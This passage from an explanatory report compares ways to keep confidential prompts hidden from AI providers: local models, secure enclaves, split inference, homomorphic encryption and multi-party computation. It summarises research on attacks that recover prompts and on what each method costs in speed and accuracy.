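A local model can still leak. If it searches the web, its queries reveal fragments of the task that can be pieced together, as in MosaicLeaks. The software that comes with the model is another risk. On its page for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI tells users to load the model with a setting that runs code downloaded with it, and that code runs inside the boundary meant to protect the secret. The firm using the model should inspect the code or keep the machine off the internet.

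The capability gap probably doesn't matter much for the firm's three questions. A model as good as the best public one of early September should be able to explain contract terms and financing, and it can read the merger rules from a current copy of the law. Sending work out makes more sense when the local model demonstrably fails at it.

### How an enclave receives a prompt

Providers usually ask customers to trust their promises about storing prompts, but some providers apparently ignored those promises in the Dragos study. A secure enclave relies on hardware instead. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine.

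Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a protocol they built at Stanford in 2025 for chatting with a model inside an enclave:

1. The client and the enclave agree on a new secret key for the session.
2. The enclave proves what it is, a step called attestation. Using keys that the manufacturers put into the chips, the server signs a report showing that it has a genuine AMD processor and a genuine NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, both in confidential mode. The report includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the software that the server started, and the client compares it with a published one.
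3. The client encrypts and signs each message and numbers it, so that nobody can alter it or send an old one again.
4. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

The first step, agreeing on a key, works even if somebody records every message. In a small example of the usual method, both sides openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The client secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The enclave secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The client then raises 19 to the power 6, and the enclave raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide their results by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their key. With much larger numbers, an eavesdropper can't feasibly work out the key from the messages.

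The attestation report also has to be tied to this key exchange. Otherwise a dishonest operator could pass on a report from a genuine enclave while decrypting the prompts on an ordinary machine.

Since each session has its own key, someone who later steals the server's long-term keys can't read old conversations. But if someone breaks the key-exchange method itself, anyone who recorded the traffic could decrypt it, which matters for information that has to stay secret for decades.

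### What an enclave costs

Inside the enclave, the model reads ordinary text, so its answers are as good as usual. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data that passes between the CPU and GPU. With 4 to 16 requests at a time, Biderman and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 28.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.6 per cent for one with 8 billion. For a 32-billion-parameter model with long prompts, the slowdown was under 1 per cent, because computation took up nearly all the time. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

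These results are encouraging but limited. The overhead rose significantly when the server handled 32 or more requests at once, as a busy provider might. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs many chips, and the data passing between them would have to be protected.

Enclaves without a confidential graphics chip are much slower, because ordinary processors run language models slowly. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, get around this by letting the enclave hand the heavy multiplications to an ordinary graphics chip. If x is a private list of numbers and W is a table of model weights, the enclave adds noise r and sends x + r. The chip returns W(x + r), and the enclave subtracts Wr to get the true answer:

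W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

With W = 3, x = 4 and r = 1,000, for example, the chip receives 1,004 and returns 3,012. The enclave subtracts 3,000 and gets 12.

In tests with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, this was nearly twice as fast as running everything in an Intel enclave. Without the noise, an attacker who read the data sent to the graphics chip could reconstruct prompts with almost 80 per cent accuracy, but with it the attacker did no better than guessing common words.

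The noise can't be arbitrarily large, because computers round very large numbers and the subtraction would then leave errors. The design therefore offers differential privacy rather than perfect secrecy. Its guarantee weakens under the composition rule as more prompts about the same secret pass through with fresh noise. An older system, Slalom, avoids this weakening by using encryption-style masks, but they require rounding the model's numbers, which makes the answers less accurate.

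### Who can still break an enclave

Biderman and colleagues trust the user's own machine, NVIDIA and AMD, but not the cloud provider or the people who run the data centre. In their demonstration, however, users also had to trust Microsoft, because it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with closed-source software that the researchers couldn't inspect. The code is an unaudited research prototype.

The hardware is also hard to check. Biderman and colleagues describe all data on the H100 as encrypted, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues cite sources that describe the graphics chip's own memory as unencrypted, and complain that public specifications are scarce. They add that an enclave may leak information through side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory use.

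Apple and Google already run services of this kind. Apple has used Private Cloud Compute since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and laptops. A device sends its request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and a relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Both mainly support the companies' own products, so the acquiring firm couldn't simply choose a model and run its research there.

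An attacker with physical access to the server is a greater threat than one attacking over a network. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, which helped the researchers recover secret keys, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. With an attestation key, an operator could run the software on an unprotected machine and still produce a report that passes the client's check. Two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted an older type of memory.

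Intel and AMD don't count physical attacks like these among the threats their enclaves must stop. This is a serious problem for a customer who distrusts the data centre's operator, since the operator has physical access. Enclaves protect better against a provider that routinely logs prompts or a thief who copies its files remotely. Even that protection depends on the details of the setup. For example, an intruder could have watched requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode.

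Even when an enclave works, its provider still sees the account, the time, and roughly how long each prompt and answer are. These records accumulate, so if the firm uses the enclave only for secret projects, a sudden rise in traffic suggests that one has begun.

Tools can undo the protection completely, because a web search sent from inside the enclave reaches the search company as readable text.

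### Reversing split inference

Split inference runs the first layers of a model, and sometimes the last, on the user's own machine, and needs no special hardware. The provider receives lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't read. Different texts almost always produce different activations, so the provider can in principle recover the original text from them.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* tested how easily an attacker could recover text from activations. The attacker didn't have the local layers, but trained a small network on about 880 activations paired with their tokens. The network recovered about 59 per cent of tokens with two local layers and about 35 per cent with eight. The test set had only 221 tokens, and results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. The attacker guessed each token without using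 the surrounding words, so the paper treats these rates as a minimum.

An attacker who has the local layers does far better. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) assumes the provider has the entire model, which is realistic if the provider owns it or anyone can download it. The attack starts with random numbers in place of the prompt and runs them through the local layers. It compares the result with the activations the provider received, adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this 2,000 times. It then replaces each set of numbers with the closest token in the model's vocabulary.

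With five layers run locally, the method recovered more than 98 per cent of the prompt tokens on each of the six Qwen3 models tested, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it took about seven minutes per prompt with one gaming graphics card.

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, got similar results with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, when the attacker had a public copy of its early layers:

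| Test | What the attacker had | Local layers | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* | About 880 labelled examples | 2 | 59% |
| *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* | About 880 labelled examples | 8 | 35% |
| Politis and Pappas | Public copy of the local layers | 6 | 94% |
| Fan and Wang | The whole model | 5 | Over 98% (Qwen3) |

The models and texts also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. But the 35 per cent figure isn't reliable when the model is public.

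One proposed defence is to retrain the local layers privately, leaving the provider with only an outdated copy of them. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) attacked such a system in *From Prompts to Responses*. In their tests, the provider had the original model, the retrained middle layers and 50 sample texts, but not the user's retrained layers. It reconstructed both the prompts and the answers, with combined scores between 0.80 and 0.99 out of 1 across nine tests. Retraining usually changes a model only slightly, so the original layers were still close to the user's retrained ones. Gu and colleagues propose training the local layers to differ more from the originals.

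Here too, more noise protects the text better but makes the answers worse. In Fan and Wang's tests on the smallest Qwen3 model, moderate noise still let the attacker recover 87 to 91 per cent of the tokens. Ten times as much stopped the attack but also ruined the answers. Their own defence adds noise in the direction meant to confuse the attacker most. In one published example, the reconstructed prompt was gibberish, but the model still gave a sensible answer.

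Even partial recovery can reveal a secret, because an observer needs only a few important words. Politis and Pappas tested a defence that mixes each activation with a private decoy. The attacker almost never reconstructed a whole passage exactly, but recovered about half to two-thirds of the names. A longer history gives the attacker more chances. With a 35 per cent chance of recovering "shipbuilder" each time the word is used, the attacker would recover it at least once in four independent attempts 82 per cent of the time.

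Split inference is also slow, because every new token requires a round trip over the network. The fastest version in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* produced 13 to 17 tokens a second. The same graphics card could run the whole 7-billion-parameter model locally at about 39 tokens a second, with no leak. Splitting is therefore useful only for models too big to run locally. If such a model is closed, its owner would first have to give users some of its layers.

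### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets the provider calculate with numbers it can't read. The firm encrypts 4 and 5, the provider adds them without decrypting them, and the firm decrypts the result, 9, with a key that only it has. A language model's calculations are mostly additions and multiplications, but the provider has to approximate some more complicated steps. In most of these schemes, each operation also adds a little noise to the encrypted values, so long calculations need computationally heavy extra steps to ensure the firm can still decrypt the result correctly.

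Secure multi-party computation instead has several servers calculate on secret shares, like those that hid the target's number. Suppose the firm wants to multiply 23 by 3, with all results wrapping around at 1,000. It gives one server 700 and another 323, which add up to 23 after wrapping. Each server multiplies its own share by 3, getting 100 and 969 after wrapping. The firm adds these and gets 69, and neither server learns anything about 23. Multiplying two secret numbers together is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, and running a language model involves such multiplications constantly.

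With both methods, a provider that follows the protocol sees little more than the timing and size of the firm's requests. Unlike with noisy numbers, repeated prompts don't gradually expose their contents. Homomorphic encryption is mainly at risk from a stolen key or a weakness in the encryption, and multi-party computation from collusion.

The obstacle to using homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation is speed. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* summarises earlier research as showing that homomorphic encryption makes a model 100 to 1,000 times slower, and multi-party computation 8 to 50 times. A local model that produces 39 tokens a second writes a 100-token answer in less than three seconds. If those ranges applied to it, the same answer would take 4 to 43 minutes with homomorphic encryption, and between 20 seconds and about two minutes with multi-party computation. These are rough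 estimates, since the paper didn't measure either method. Batan Arachchige and colleagues add that both methods require changes to the model and assume that some of the computation happens in the open, for example on the client's machine.

| Option | Who must be trusted | Does leakage grow with the history? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | The organisation's own staff, machines and software | No, unless the model uses outside tools | Ready, but the best open models need server hardware |
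| Secure enclave | The chip makers, the enclave's software and anyone with physical access to the server | Contents stay hidden while the enclave holds, but records of time, size and account build up | In commercial use, with known physical attacks |
| Split inference | The provider, which can often rebuild the text | Yes | Working prototypes, unsafe for secrets if the provider has the model |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption method and whoever holds the key | Only through time, size and account | Research, too slow for everyday use |
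| Multi-party computation | Enough of the servers not to collude | Only through time, size and account, unless the servers collude | Early systems, still slow |
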